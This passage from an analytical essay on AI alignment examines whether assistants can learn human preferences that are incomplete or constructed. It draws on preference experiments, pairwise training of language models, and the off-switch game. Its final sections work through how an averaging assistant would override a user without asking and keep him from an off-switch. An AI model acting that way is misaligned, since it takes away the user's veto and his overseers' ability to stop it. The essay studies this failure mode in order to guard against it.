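Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are "constructed, not basic". Each stage of their model (evaluating, weighing and deciding) can take real mental effort. For instance, a person judging whether an action was helpful has to estimate what someone else was trying to do and then whether the action brought them closer to doing it.

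She doesn't have to repeat this work every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people can store the results of earlier decisions and act from habit. This would explain why choosing groceries is easy, since a regular shopper decided long ago which bread to buy.

In this model, weighing depends on the context, and it is where the wording of a question could most easily affect Ben. He doesn't normally average his two standards, but he might if someone insisted on an answer. Let w be the weight he gives to keeping more of his life, with the rest going to getting over grief and old quarrels. The value he arrives at for perfect memory is

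10w − 8(1 − w) = 18w − 8

which is above zero when w is above 4/9. If his assistant asks while he is looking through family photographs, he might give the first standard a weight of 0.6 and arrive at +2.8. If it asks after a tense phone call with his brother, he might give it 0.3 and arrive at −2.6.

The person with the question for the neurologist had the same formula, but her unknown was a probability that evidence could help her estimate. Ben's w has no value until he has to weigh the two standards, so evidence can't help him estimate it beforehand.

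The road safety study suggests that the form of the question also matters. If Ben has to choose, he may give most weight to whichever standard seems more important. If he has to name the bonus that would make perfect memory acceptable, he may think more about the money. An assistant that asked both questions could get incompatible answers even if Ben made no mistake in either.

### Partial models and the answer "money"

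In a related account by Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, people have many partial models of the world, each with clear preferences inside it. These models work in ordinary situations but may contradict one another elsewhere. A process of synthesis makes a person's reward function out of these pieces.

Armstrong illustrates the difference with an imagined conversation. An assistant asks a person what she really wants, and she says money. It asks whether she is sure, and she says yes. If the assistant assumes that she knows her true reward function, it accepts her answer and tries to make her as rich as possible.

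An assistant that expects only partial models would keep investigating, looking for situations in which money is separated from the things that usually go with it. For example, it might ask how she would feel about having a lot of money if she couldn't buy anything and everyone despised her. Armstrong accepts that the synthesis might still fail after this further investigation.

A defender of assistance games could object that a good Bayesian assistant would not stop so soon, since two short answers are compatible with "money, as long as people still like me". That is true if the assistant expects people to speak carelessly. But the human in an assistance game is supposed to teach the assistant. If she knew that she cared about being liked, and knew what the assistant would do with her answer, she would have mentioned it, so the assistant can take her silence as evidence that she doesn't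 care. Someone who had never imagined being rich and despised would also not mention it, but her silence would not show whether she cares.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong denies that there is "a true essence of human value" for an AI to find. He says that people have pieces of values that apply to the environments they have lived in or imagined, and that someone has to extend these pieces to new environments.

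Sometimes an idea has only one sensible extension, as when we still call a repainted car a car, but sometimes it has several. The old idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot or cold people feel. Cora's idea of privacy may divide similarly.

Armstrong also described a toy problem on AXRP. An AI's training pictures show smiling people with the word "happy" and unsmiling people with the word "sad", so its goal could concern either the faces or the words. Once the AI can change the words, they no longer reliably match the faces. Armstrong proposed that the AI should detect this and generate several candidates for what its goal might now be, instead of continuing with one.

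This is good advice for Cora's assistant, but the candidates still leave a choice of method. A synthesis could begin with her particular preferences and fit them to her meta-preferences (her preferences about what she should value), or begin with the meta-preferences and adjust the rest. Armstrong doesn't know which is better. If the two methods led to different views of the merger, whoever chose between them would have helped decide what Cora wants.

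### Alignment when the assistant shapes the answer

Slovic reports an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean that doctors already face a version of this problem when they seek informed consent. On the usual view, the doctor supplies the facts and the patient supplies the preferences. If explaining the options helps to create the preferences, the doctor can't avoid influencing them. MacLean wants doctors to take part in this process consciously without dominating the patient, but he offers no simple rules for doing so.

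Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to write down such rules for AI. They let the person's preferences change as the interaction goes on. At each step t, x is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences and b is her beliefs. The assistant takes an action a, and m describes how it frames the options and asks its questions. Together these determine the probabilities for the next step:

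(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

In the original assistance game, θ never changes, but here the way an assistant phrases a question helps determine what the person later wants.

An assistant that only tried to satisfy θ could do so by making the person easier to please, an incentive that a later section discusses. Kanwal and Tran therefore limit how it may pursue her well-being. It should not cause too much conflict between her passing wants and her lasting values, and at the end she should be able to endorse what happened. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. If it is unsure what she wants, it should favour keeping her options open.

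Another limit restricts the assistant's influence directly. It applies to the difference between the preferences a person is expected to have with the assistant and those she is expected to have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a pupil, a human tutor. The difference must stay below one threshold at each step and below another in total.

Much depends on this limit because, as Carlsmith pointed out, endorsement after the fact is too easy to get. But the limit as Kanwal and Tran write it has a loophole. Suppose Cora leans neither way on the merger, a leaning of 0. Her assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to compare the merger to a marriage, which would move her to −5, or to a long autobiography, which would move her to +5. Her expected leaning is still 0, so the measured influence is zero, even though the assistant's comparison will settle the question whichever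 way the coin lands. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes instead of the averages would close the loophole.

The baseline is harder to specify. If only the assistant would have raised the merger, Cora would have no view of it without the assistant, and it's unclear how far a person moves when they go from having no view to having one. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the measure of distance, or the thresholds.

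They also keep a hidden target, because the assistant is supposed to estimate the person's "true experienced well-being" over the whole course of events, which nobody can observe directly. Well-being may be more definite than preference, but Ben's two standards are partly standards for what a good life is, so the same doubt arises about whether there is a fact about which kind of memory would give him the better life.

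### What stable values leave to discover

If people don't have the kind of preferences economists assume, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade ask, "what do they have instead?" Their answer is attitudes, meaning that people like or dislike things with some intensity and will express this in dollars if a survey requires it.

The best reply to the construction view is that people can make a preference on the spot and still base it on something stable. This would explain why the business students agreed about the keyboard and the trackball, and why the two groups who compared causes of death gave nearly the same multiples. Kanwal and Tran themselves describe abstract values as relatively persistent.

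Suppose a woman sees a flat she has never thought about. She works out that it is near her office, gets the morning sun and costs less than her present one, and decides she would rather live there. She had no stored ranking of the two flats, but someone who knew what she cared about could have predicted her decision. An assistant that called this an unknown preference would do no harm, because she would have reached the same ranking whether it mentioned the rent or the sunlight first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI could learn people's values by working backwards through the stages from their decisions. They add that decisions alone might not reveal enough, and that language models could supply some of the missing information, because these models have learned from human writing how people use words such as "helpful".

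The reply works for the flat because the woman's values determine the answer. It works only in part for Ben. An assistant could learn his two standards and correctly predict that he would accept perfect memory with a bonus of 20 and refuse it with a penalty of 20. For amounts in between, where his standards disagree, it could predict his answer only by also predicting how someone would word the question. If the assistant were going to ask the question itself, it would be predicting the effect of its own wording.

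An assistant has less to discover about Cora. Her values may be as stable as anyone's, but she doesn't yet know how to apply them to the merger. Even if the assistant learned everything she has ever thought about privacy, it would still have to wait for her to decide what privacy should mean for two people with one past.

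## Whether behaviour can tell the two cases apart

Before an assistant can wait for someone to make up her mind, it has to know that she hasn't already done so, and it can observe only what she says and does. Whether Ben picks perfect memory (x) or ordinary memory (o), someone who prefers that option could have made the same choice. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2004), in *Are preferences incomplete?*, conclude that incomplete preferences "cannot be directly revealed through choice behavior". This is true of a single choice between two options, but repeated choices and choices with a third option provide more information.

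### An even split

Suppose the assistant asks Ben to choose between x and o on ten occasions, always as a forced choice, and he picks each of them five times. A standard model of choice assumes that people compare utilities after adding a random error to each one. If the errors follow a bell curve of width σ, the probability of choosing x is

P(x over o) = Φ((u(x) − u(o)) / (√2 × σ))

Here Φ maps 0 to one half, large positive numbers to almost 1, and large negative numbers to almost 0. The Boltzmann rule gives a curve of similar shape. In both models, a person with equal utilities for the two options chooses each half the time.

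An assistant with such a model would therefore infer from Ben's even split that x is worth about 0 to him. It would infer the same about the indifferent person, correctly in her case. It would also predict that a small bonus would persuade either of them.

### How conflict comes to look like error

In their Lemma 4, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational person with two utility functions will look error-prone if she has to choose between options that she can't compare. They assume that she settles each forced choice by averaging her two utilities with a weight w, and that w varies from one occasion to the next. The weight follows a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. Its average is t, and a strength s determines how closely w stays to t. When s is large, the typical deviation is about

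τ = √(t(1 − t) / s)

Let d₁ be the advantage of x over o on the first utility function, and d₂ its advantage on the second. The averaged advantage is

w d₁ + (1 − w) d₂ = d₂ + w(d₁ − d₂)

Only w varies, so this quantity has a mean of t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂ and a typical deviation of τ × |d₁ − d₂|. For large s the distribution of w is close to a bell curve, which gives

P(x over o) ≈ Φ((t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂) / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|))

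This has the same form as the standard formula, except that the error grows with the distance between the two verdicts instead of being the same size for every pair of options.

For Ben, d₁ is 10 and d₂ is −8, so the verdicts are 18 apart. If t is 0.5 and s is 25, then τ is 0.1 and the typical error is 1.8. The mean advantage is 1, so Ben chooses x with probability Φ(1/1.8), or about 0.71. To his assistant, he looks like someone who values x at +1 and often makes mistakes. This affects whether the assistant should defer to him, as the next section explains.

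The formula also suggests two ways to catch the assistant's error. One is to ask Ben to choose between perfect memory with a bonus of 0.5 and perfect memory without it. Both standards favour the bonus, the distance between them is 0, and he takes the bonus every time. A person whose errors were always 1.8 in size would take it only about 61% of the time.

The other test is to raise the stakes. If everything in the decision mattered ten times as much, x would score +100 on one of Ben's standards and −80 on the other. The mean advantage and the error would both be ten times larger, so he would still choose x 71% of the time. Someone who had valued x at +1 with errors of 1.8 would now value it at +10 with the same errors, and would almost always choose it. An experimenter could raise the stakes tenfold in a choice about money, but not in one about perfect memory.

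The lemma fits Ben imperfectly, because t represents the weight that the person intends to use, and nothing about Ben as described in the earlier sections determines such a weight. If he had one, we could say that he valued x at 10t − 8(1 − t) all along and applied his own rule badly. Treating every weight as equally likely might suit him better. He would then choose x whenever w came out above 4/9, which happens 56% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues note that other ways of settling a forced choice also make a rational person look error-prone, so their general point doesn't depend on the Beta distribution.

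### Ten questions, then ten more

An assistant can use Bayes' rule to infer why Ben's choices split evenly. It might consider three explanations: he has a definite preference, he is indifferent, or he has a gap in his preferences. If he has a definite preference, he would choose x with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which option he prefers. For now, the other two explanations both give a probability of 0.5.

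The probability of any particular sequence with five choices of each option is

definite preference: 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ = 0.0000059

indifference or a gap: 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098

The second number is about 165 times the first. Ten questions make a definite preference very unlikely, unless the assistant was almost certain beforehand that there was one. But no number of questions of this kind would help distinguish indifference from a gap.

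The assistant therefore runs the small-improvement test in the same way, asking ten more questions in which x comes with a bonus. Ben again splits five to five. If an indifferent person would take the improved option with probability 0.9, and a person with a gap would still take it half the time, the same arithmetic shows that Ben's answers are about 165 times as probable under a gap as under indifference. An assistant that had thought indifference ten times as likely as a gap would now think a gap about 16 times as likely as indifference.

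The result is sensitive to small changes in the answers. If Ben had taken the improved option seven times out of ten, the evidence would have favoured a gap by only about 2 to 1. If he had taken it eight times, the evidence would have favoured indifference.

The ratio of 165 to 1 is also sensitive to the assumed 0.9, since an indifferent person might hardly notice the bonus. If σ is 2, then under the standard formula she takes x with a bonus of 0.5 only 57% of the time. An even split is then almost as likely under indifference as under a gap, and the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1.

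A designer can check this by asking the person to choose between x with the bonus and x without it. Under the standard formula, an indifferent person should take the bonus as often then as when the other option is o. If she takes it nine times out of ten when both options are perfect memory, but five times out of ten when the other option is ordinary memory, she can clearly see the bonus. A defender of complete preferences could reply that people make fewer errors when two options differ in only one respect. This seems likely, so the check is useful but not conclusive.

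The designer can also increase the bonus until any indifferent person would take it. But a larger bonus makes it less plausible that Ben still splits evenly. If every weight is equally likely, he takes x with probability (10 + b)/18 when the bonus is b, and he always takes it once b reaches 8.

| Bonus added to x | Indifferent person, σ = 2 | Ben, every weight equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
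| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

With the small bonus, the two people behave almost identically. With the bonus of 5, they differ, but an assistant would need about forty questions on average to reach odds of 165 to 1 that Ben has a gap. Ten questions are enough only if he makes his forced choices in a way that ignores the bonus, such as by tossing a mental coin.

All these calculations treat Ben's answers as independent, but he might repeat an earlier answer just to be consistent. He can also have his memory permanently altered only once, so at least nineteen of the twenty questions would have to be hypothetical.

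### A value that changes from day to day

Forced choices also have a limitation that more questions cannot remove. If the weight w that Ben gives his first standard varies at random, so does the value he arrives at, 18w − 8. Another person might always have a definite value for perfect memory, but one that varies with her mood in exactly the way 18w − 8 does. She and Ben would give the same answers with the same probabilities, with or without a bonus. Their forced choices therefore cannot show that she has a ranking at every moment and he has none.

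This difficulty is a special case of a more general problem with inferring preferences from behaviour. The same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and ways of acting on them, including one in which people try to get what they want least. In a 2018 result that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that favouring simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd ones.

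Inconsistent choices are therefore ambiguous evidence. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) describe many experiments in which people who faced the same risky decision repeatedly often chose differently. Researchers often take this as evidence against stable and complete preferences, but people's preferences could be complete and still change between choices.

To try to tell the two cases apart, experimenters have let people postpone a choice between two options, leave it to chance, or say that they can't rank the options.

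### Paying to postpone

A person who already knows what she wants has no reason to give anything up for more time to decide. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, builds a test on this idea by assuming that someone is indecisive between two options if, and only if, she strictly prefers postponing the choice to committing to either of them now.

Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer ran an experiment in two sessions. In the first, participants could choose between a certain gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains, or postpone the choice to the second. An indifferent person might also postpone, since she would lose nothing by waiting. The experimenters therefore added a small extra gain for choosing in the first session, which an indifferent person would take. This is the small-improvement test again, applied to the timing of the choice. Some participants still postponed, and *Are preferences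 complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006) reports that preferences were "significantly incomplete".

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues ran a similar experiment with goods that people could take home. As Nielsen and Rigotti describe it, one group had to choose among headsets, while another could pay a small cost to defer the choice until the end of the experiment. About 35% of people deferred, and choices were more consistent in the group that could defer than in the group that had to choose.

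These results are good evidence that people can be undecided without being indifferent. They are weaker evidence of gaps, because Ana might also pay for a week to work out what she wants. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) makes the related criticism that people may postpone because they expect their preferences to change, they like to keep their options open, or finding out more takes effort. Some people in the headset experiment did seem to learn their preferences during it.

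How people use the extra time may be more informative than the purchase itself. Someone who comes back with a firm answer and keeps to it behaves as Ana would, while someone who would pay for another week, and then another, looks more like Ben.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, used two urns to find people who could not rank a pair of prospects. Participants chose red or black and would win €15 if a ball of that colour was drawn. Each urn held 100 balls. Participants knew the proportions in urn A, but only a colleague who took no other part in the experiment knew how many balls in urn B were red.

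Participants made 21 decisions, in which the number of red balls in Urn A fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five while Urn B stayed the same. In each decision, they could pick an urn or choose a middle option, which left the choice to a fair random device. Someone who treats Urn B as equivalent to exactly 45 winning balls, for example, finds the urns equal at only one point, so she should take the middle option at most once. Someone who can say only that Urn B is worth between 35 and 60 winning balls might take it six times.

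About half of the participants took it more than once. In a second version, which replaced the unknown urn with a certain payment, hardly anyone took it more than once. This counts against the explanation that people failed to notice small differences, since the steps in Urn A were just as small. The result held when the prize for Urn B was increased.

People might also pick the middle option because they like to spread their risk. If a participant suspects that Urn B is a bad bet but isn't sure, tossing a coin between the urns gives her some protection, so she could have a complete ranking that puts the coin toss first. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added a task to separate the two explanations. Of the people whose choices had been puzzling, about half behaved as if they had gaps in their preferences and about a third as if they liked to randomise.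 The rest fitted both descriptions. By these shares, roughly a quarter of all participants showed a pattern that fits gaps but not a taste for randomising.

The middle option read "I am indifferent between the two urns", so someone with a gap in her preferences could express it only by saying something false. An assistant that took her answer literally would have recorded her as indifferent. The gap was revealed only because she gave the same answer for different urns that could not all be equal to Urn B.

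To study the distinction further, Halevy and colleagues asked 218 students at the University of Toronto to bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each bet, a student named the chance of winning at which she would give up the bet for a lottery, either as a single number or as a range. If the lottery fell inside her range, she received the bet or the lottery with equal probability. She could also mix the two bets in any proportion.

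Consider a student who names a range of 45% to 55% for each bet. At the top of the range, she accepts a coin toss between the bet on the left shape and a 55% lottery, when she could have had the lottery for certain. If her preferences are complete, the coin toss must be at least as good as the lottery to her. The same is true of the bet on the right shape. Someone who likes to spread her risk should then find a half-and-half mixture of the two coin tosses at least as good as a 55% chance as well. But one of the two bets always wins, so the mixture simply gives her a chance of

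0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 55% = 52.5%

Anyone who wants the prize prefers a 55% chance of winning it to a 52.5% chance. Her answers therefore conflict with complete preferences, even under a very permissive assumption about why she might want to mix.

The students named at least one range in 41% of all rounds, and in 43% of those rounds their answers conflicted with every model in this broad class. When students mixed the two bets, Halevy and colleagues could attribute 32% of the cases to indifference and 38% to spreading risk, but the remaining 30% fitted neither explanation. They treat this share as a lower bound on incompleteness, because people with gaps in their preferences can also give answers that happen to fit a complete ranking.

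In this study, each student saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost exactly the same areas. The students were about equally good at betting on the larger shape (58% for the squares and 55% for the rectangles, not a statistically significant difference). If the study had recorded only whether these forced bets were correct, the two tasks would have looked the same. But the chances the students gave each bet differed. For the squares, half of the students gave each bet a chance of exactly 50%, and 32% named a range. For the rectangles, 18% gave each bet exactly 50%, and 54% named a range.

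The rectangle bets resemble Ben's decision in that students had to weigh two lengths against each other. Unlike his decision, though, they had a factual answer, because one rectangle was larger and a ruler would have shown which. The urn bets also had a factual answer, which participants could check by inspecting the urns afterwards. Everyone in both experiments wanted to win, so their indecision came from a missing fact, which makes them more like the person who needed to ask a neurologist than like Ben. The experiments show that people can lack a ranking because their beliefs are imprecise, and that careful methods can detect this. They don't show whether people also lack rankings because their values conflict.

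### Asking people directly

Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment comes closest to answering whether behaviour can distinguish the two cases. They gave 639 people online a series of choices between two gambles, whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. Nielsen and Rigotti attributed most gaps in people's preferences to tastes rather than beliefs.

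To give people a reason to be honest, the experimenters fed each person's answers to an algorithm that estimated their preferences and then chose a gamble for them from a pair they had never seen. The algorithm ignored every "I don't know", so people could say this to avoid receiving a gamble based on answers they didn't believe in.

Only about 3% of all answers were "I don't know", and people did not use it to mean indifference. When a gamble appeared next to an identical copy of itself, 93% called the two exactly the same, and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People tended to answer "I don't know" when the gambles were very different from each other, and to report indifference when they were more alike.

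Given these figures, an honest "I don't know" is quite informative. If even one in ten people with a gap in their preferences would give that answer, it is more than ten times as likely from them as from someone comparing two identical gambles. A single question that allows "I don't know" may therefore distinguish a gap from equality better than many forced choices.

It does not separate a gap from an unknown preference, because Ana would also say "I don't know how I rank them". In another part of the same study, the experimenters hid some of the payoffs from 200 new participants and expressed others as needlessly complicated sums. Of these participants, 76% said at least once that they didn't know, compared with 39% in the main experiment. They presumably wanted more money, as everyone else did, but were missing a number or the patience to work it out. Missing facts mattered less in the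 main experiment, but some people there might have had a definite attitude to risk that they had never put into words.

Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme doesn't guarantee honest answers and gives people no way to teach the algorithm that they would rather randomise. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that their scheme could in theory reward other strategies, but they use checks like the identical gambles to argue that people answered truthfully.

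The same participants also faced all the comparisons as forced choices. In 14% of the cases where they had stated a clear preference, they now chose the other gamble. Cycles, in which a participant preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, were also more common, at 4.0% of forced choices compared with 1.7% when participants could decline to rank the gambles. The comparisons where many people said "I don't know" were mostly the same ones where other people reversed their choices, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of gambles.

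Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that the reversals reveal gaps people aren't aware of. If we count these gaps, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences, which seems much too high to accept. When two gambles are worth nearly the same to someone, she is more likely both to make an error and to say she isn't sure, so the correlations would appear even if everyone had a complete ranking. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't separate hidden gaps from random variation in people's choices.

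Response time doesn't help much either. People took about 10.5 seconds on average to say they didn't know, compared with 8.8 for a clear preference, but the difference could be due to chance. It almost disappeared in the forced version.

Estimates of how common gaps are depend heavily on the method. In one study that Nielsen and Rigotti review, answering "I do not know" left the choice to the experimenter, and about 10% of people showed indecision. In another, people could mark the rows of a price list where they were unsure, and 87% marked at least one. An assistant could not use either figure as the probability that its own user has a gap.

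The participants in these experiments compared money, headsets, urns and shapes, none of which is a novel state. The unknown urn and the dictionary bet were unfamiliar gambles, but their prizes were ordinary. The tendency to say "I don't know" when comparing very different gambles suggests that gaps would be more common when comparing perfect memory with ordinary memory, which differ far more than any two gambles. This is an extrapolation, and it would be unwise to quantify it.

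### Letting people report indecision to an AI system

Developers often train language models on forced choices. They show a person two answers to the same request, record which one she chooses, and use many of these choices to train a model that scores new answers. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the procedure is "flawed from the start" because the person cannot say that she finds the answers incomparable.

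The flaw may be small for much of this data. Nielsen and Rigotti found gaps in so few comparisons that they consider forced choice a reasonable approximation in simple experiments. Someone who has to pick between two soup recipes probably loses little, but may lose more when picking between two answers about whether to move a parent into a care home.

Researchers have studied this with serious moral choices, including kidney allocation. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) discusses two earlier papers on it. In 2021, Duncan McElfresh and colleagues proposed several mathematical models of indecision, some based on how desirable the options are and others on how much they differ. In 2024, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues added to evidence that answers to pairwise questions can be unstable and that forced answers may hide indecision. Few people have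 had to decide who should receive a kidney, so these choices are less familiar than gambles. They still aren't novel states in the sense used here, since people have long experience of illness, age and death.

Flanigan and Si model a person as having several priorities, each with its own complete ranking. Their running example is an automated vehicle that must choose which of two groups to spare. A person might want it to save as many people as possible and also to save members of her family. If her mother is in one group and a thousand strangers are in the other, these priorities strongly favour opposite answers, which Flanigan and Si call conflict. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, no priority favours either, which they call indifference. They prove that standard choice models correspond to a special case in which all the evidence is reduced to a single difference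 in score. These models therefore treat both conflict and indifference as noise, in between a decisive answer for one option and a decisive answer for the other.

The effects were tested on simulated people, with a learning program that chose its questions to get as much information as possible from each answer. In one set of simulations, people had to choose even when undecided, and they then did so in a way the program didn't account for, such as following their most important priority, leaning to one side or answering at random. This made the program much less accurate on some measures and only modestly less accurate on others.

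Letting people report conflict or indifference substantially reduced the number of questions the program needed. Even a general "I'm undecided" that covered both states helped. From an undecided answer, the program can infer that the priorities are close to balanced in that case, whereas from a decisive answer it can infer only which side outweighed the other. If Ben answered that he was undecided, the assistant would learn that its question fell somewhere inside his 18-unit range.

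The simulated people knew whether they were in conflict or indifferent because the program that generated them had assigned them priorities. A real person might feel only that the question was hard. The simulations therefore show how useful reports of conflict or indifference would be if people could make them accurately. The identical gambles in Nielsen and Rigotti's study provide some evidence that people can recognise plain indifference, but the study did not test whether they can also tell conflict from a preference they haven't worked out.

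Flanigan and Si identify another reason why a person's answers can look inconsistent. Someone may want an allocation rule to divide kidneys proportionately between two groups of patients. Whether she picks one patient over another then depends on who receives the other kidneys, which she isn't told. She may have a complete ranking of allocation rules and still hesitate over every individual case. Some priorities of this kind don't show up at all in answers about individual cases, so a learning program could not recover them from any number of comparisons.

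For language models, the closest existing remedy is to let people declare a tie. Flanigan and Si report that Liu and colleagues tried this in 2024 and found that ignoring ties makes learning less accurate. But the usual models of ties would misrepresent Ben. They give each answer a score and treat a tie as most likely when the scores are equal. If Ben declared a tie between perfect and ordinary memory, such a model would assign the two nearly equal value for him. Forced choices led to the same mistake, but the assistant would now make it with more confidence. A tie button records only that a person didn't choose, so recording a gap in their preferences requires a separate option on the form and a model that can represent that answer.

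### What would settle the matter

A better experiment would present, as realistically as possible, an option that nobody has lived with, and give people more ways to answer. Besides choosing, they could say that the options were equal, that their reasons conflicted, that they were missing a fact, or that they needed time to think. The experimenters would then supply the facts and the time. If most of the people who asked for facts or time then gave firm answers, and gave the same answers months later when the questions were reworded, they probably had preferences that they hadn't yet worked out.

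The experimenters would also vary the order in which people considered the arguments. Suppose that 80% of the people who first heard about dementia ended up accepting perfect memory, compared with 30% of those who first heard about bereavement. If the experimenters had assigned the order at random, it must have determined the answer for roughly half of the people or more. Those people would have no ranking that reflection was bound to uncover. Equal percentages would be harder to interpret, because the order might have moved equal numbers of people in opposite directions.

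Some people would remain undecided after all this. The experimenters could offer them increasingly large bonuses, and check that they noticed the same bonuses when the options were otherwise identical. If a person reliably noticed a bonus, said that her reasons still conflicted, and stayed undecided until the bonus was large, that would be about as clear a case of a gap as behaviour could provide.

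An assistant could run only part of this experiment on its own user. Ben cannot hear about dementia first and also hear about bereavement first, so the assistant would have to estimate the effect of the order on him from other people. Someone could also claim that Ben has a ranking that no facts, time or questions will reveal. No behaviour could refute that claim, but an assistant could not learn such a ranking either, and would have to help him without it.

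## Whether asking and deferring still work when there is no preference

In the off-switch game, it was worth waiting for Ana's answer and deferring to it because the answer depended on how much she valued perfect memory. Ben doesn't put a single value on perfect memory, so his answer may not depend on any such value.

### An answer decided by a mental coin

Suppose Ben's assistant proposes perfect memory and waits for his answer. Ben feels he has to say something, so he says yes or no effectively at random.

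If the assistant averages Ben's two standards, it values perfect memory at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1. If it also knows that his answer will be random, it values deferring at only 0.5, because he will say yes half the time and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant therefore gives Ben permanent perfect memory without asking him. It expects an off-switch to reduce the value of the outcome by 0.5, so it also has a mild reason to keep Ben away from one.

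The result doesn't depend on giving the standards equal weight. If the first standard has weight w, acting is worth 18w − 8 and deferring is worth half as much. Acting is best when w is above 4/9 and doing nothing is best when w is below 4/9, so asking Ben doesn't improve the outcome at any weight.

An assistant that mistakes Ben for Ana will behave better at first. It expects deferring to be worth 5, so it waits for his answer. But if the assistant thinks he never makes mistakes and the coin comes up yes, it becomes certain that perfect memory is worth +10 to him, and would pay a fee of 9 on his behalf for it. If the coin comes up no, it becomes certain that perfect memory is worth −8 to him, and would turn it down even with a bonus of 7. Neither decision goes against Ben's preferences, because both fall within his gap, but the assistant would be mistaking the result of a coin flip for a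 preference.

Scoring each standard separately gives a different picture:

| The assistant's move | First standard | Second standard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give him perfect memory at once | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Propose it and follow his coin toss | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No move is better than another on both standards. The argument for overriding Ben came entirely from averaging, which Ben doesn't do. But this table doesn't give the assistant a reason to defer either.

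### Uncertainty that no evidence can reduce

Stuart Russell has pointed out that if a machine can never resolve its uncertainty about its objective, the uncertainty doesn't affect what it does. It ranks plans by their average score under the possible objectives, exactly as a machine with that average as its one fixed objective would. The two machines can behave differently only if evidence about the objective might arrive before they act.

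The assistant could always get more evidence of this kind about Ana, but not about which of Ben's standards really counts, because nothing about him determines that. At least on this question, an averaging assistant that understands Ben therefore has the kind of fixed objective that assistance games were supposed to avoid.

In practice, an assistant won't be sure which kind of person it is helping. Let q be the probability that its user has a definite value, as Ana does, and suppose that otherwise the user is like Ben. Deferring is then worth

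5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 4.5q

which is more than the 1 it gets by acting whenever q is above 1/9. So even a modest chance that the user knows what she wants is enough to make the assistant wait.

This is reassuring until the assistant gets better at recognising gaps. Suppose it offers Ben a button for "my reasons conflict", he presses it, and q falls to 5%. Deferring is then worth about 0.73, so the assistant goes ahead without him. Ben's honest answer has lost him his veto, so a user who understood the system would have a reason to pretend to be sure. The methods in the previous section could therefore make an averaging assistant less safe. A designer who wants an assistant to detect gaps also has to change how it scores outcomes when it finds one.

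### How forced choices weaken the case for deferring

Benavoli and colleagues work out when deferring is best in a more general model. The human first sends the assistant a record of her choices. The assistant uses it to form beliefs about how much she values the new option and the status quo, and then acts, does nothing or defers. Their Proposition 1 covers a human with a single utility function:

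| | The assistant is certain of her utilities | The assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **She chooses without error** | Deferring ties with the better of the other two moves | Deferring is always optimal |
| **She sometimes chooses wrongly** | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the numbers |

Deferring to her is never worse when she makes no errors, because she, like Ana, picks the better option whatever her utilities are. If she does make errors and the assistant already knows which option is better, asking her can only introduce a mistake.

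Forced choices make Ben look error-prone. In the previous section, he seemed to value perfect memory at +1 but picked it only 71% of the time. If the assistant is certain of that +1, deferring is worth 0.71 and acting is worth 1, so it acts.

The formula that Benavoli and colleagues derive also shows how uncertain the assistant must be to keep deferring. If its estimate of Ben's value is +1 with a standard deviation of 9, the same uncertainty Ana's assistant started with, deferring is worth about 4. The advantage of deferring disappears when the standard deviation falls to about 1.5. Every forced answer tends to narrow the estimate, so the more questions Ben answers, the closer the assistant comes to no longer deferring to him.

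An assistant that doesn't track its uncertainty reaches this point immediately. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which an assistant learned from 30 error-prone choices. A version that kept only its best guess about the human's utilities never deferred.

If a person's only problem is that she can't perceive a small difference between two options, an assistant that knows which is slightly better for her can reasonably spare her the trouble of choosing. Ben's choices may look like hers, but the assistant doesn't know of a better option for him, because neither is better on both of his standards.

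### Letting Ben leave the options unranked

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report that they can't compare two options, and scoring outcomes on each utility function separately. The assistant then counts one move as better than another only if the first *dominates* the second. In the simplest version, this means the first scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one.

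Their Proposition 5 states that if the human chooses without error, no other move dominates deferring, whether or not the assistant is certain of her utilities. In their model, the human allows a new option only if it is better than the status quo. Ben would therefore stop the proposal, so deferring would score (0, 0). Acting would score (10, −8), which is worse on the second standard, so the assistant can no longer justify overriding him by claiming that acting is better.

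This result is weaker than Proposition 1, under which deferring to Ana was *optimal*. With Ben, deferring and acting are both only *undominated*, so Proposition 5 allows the assistant to defer but doesn't require it to. Benavoli and colleagues add that an assistant takes no action when it can't compare its options, but that is a further rule about how to choose, which the next section discusses.

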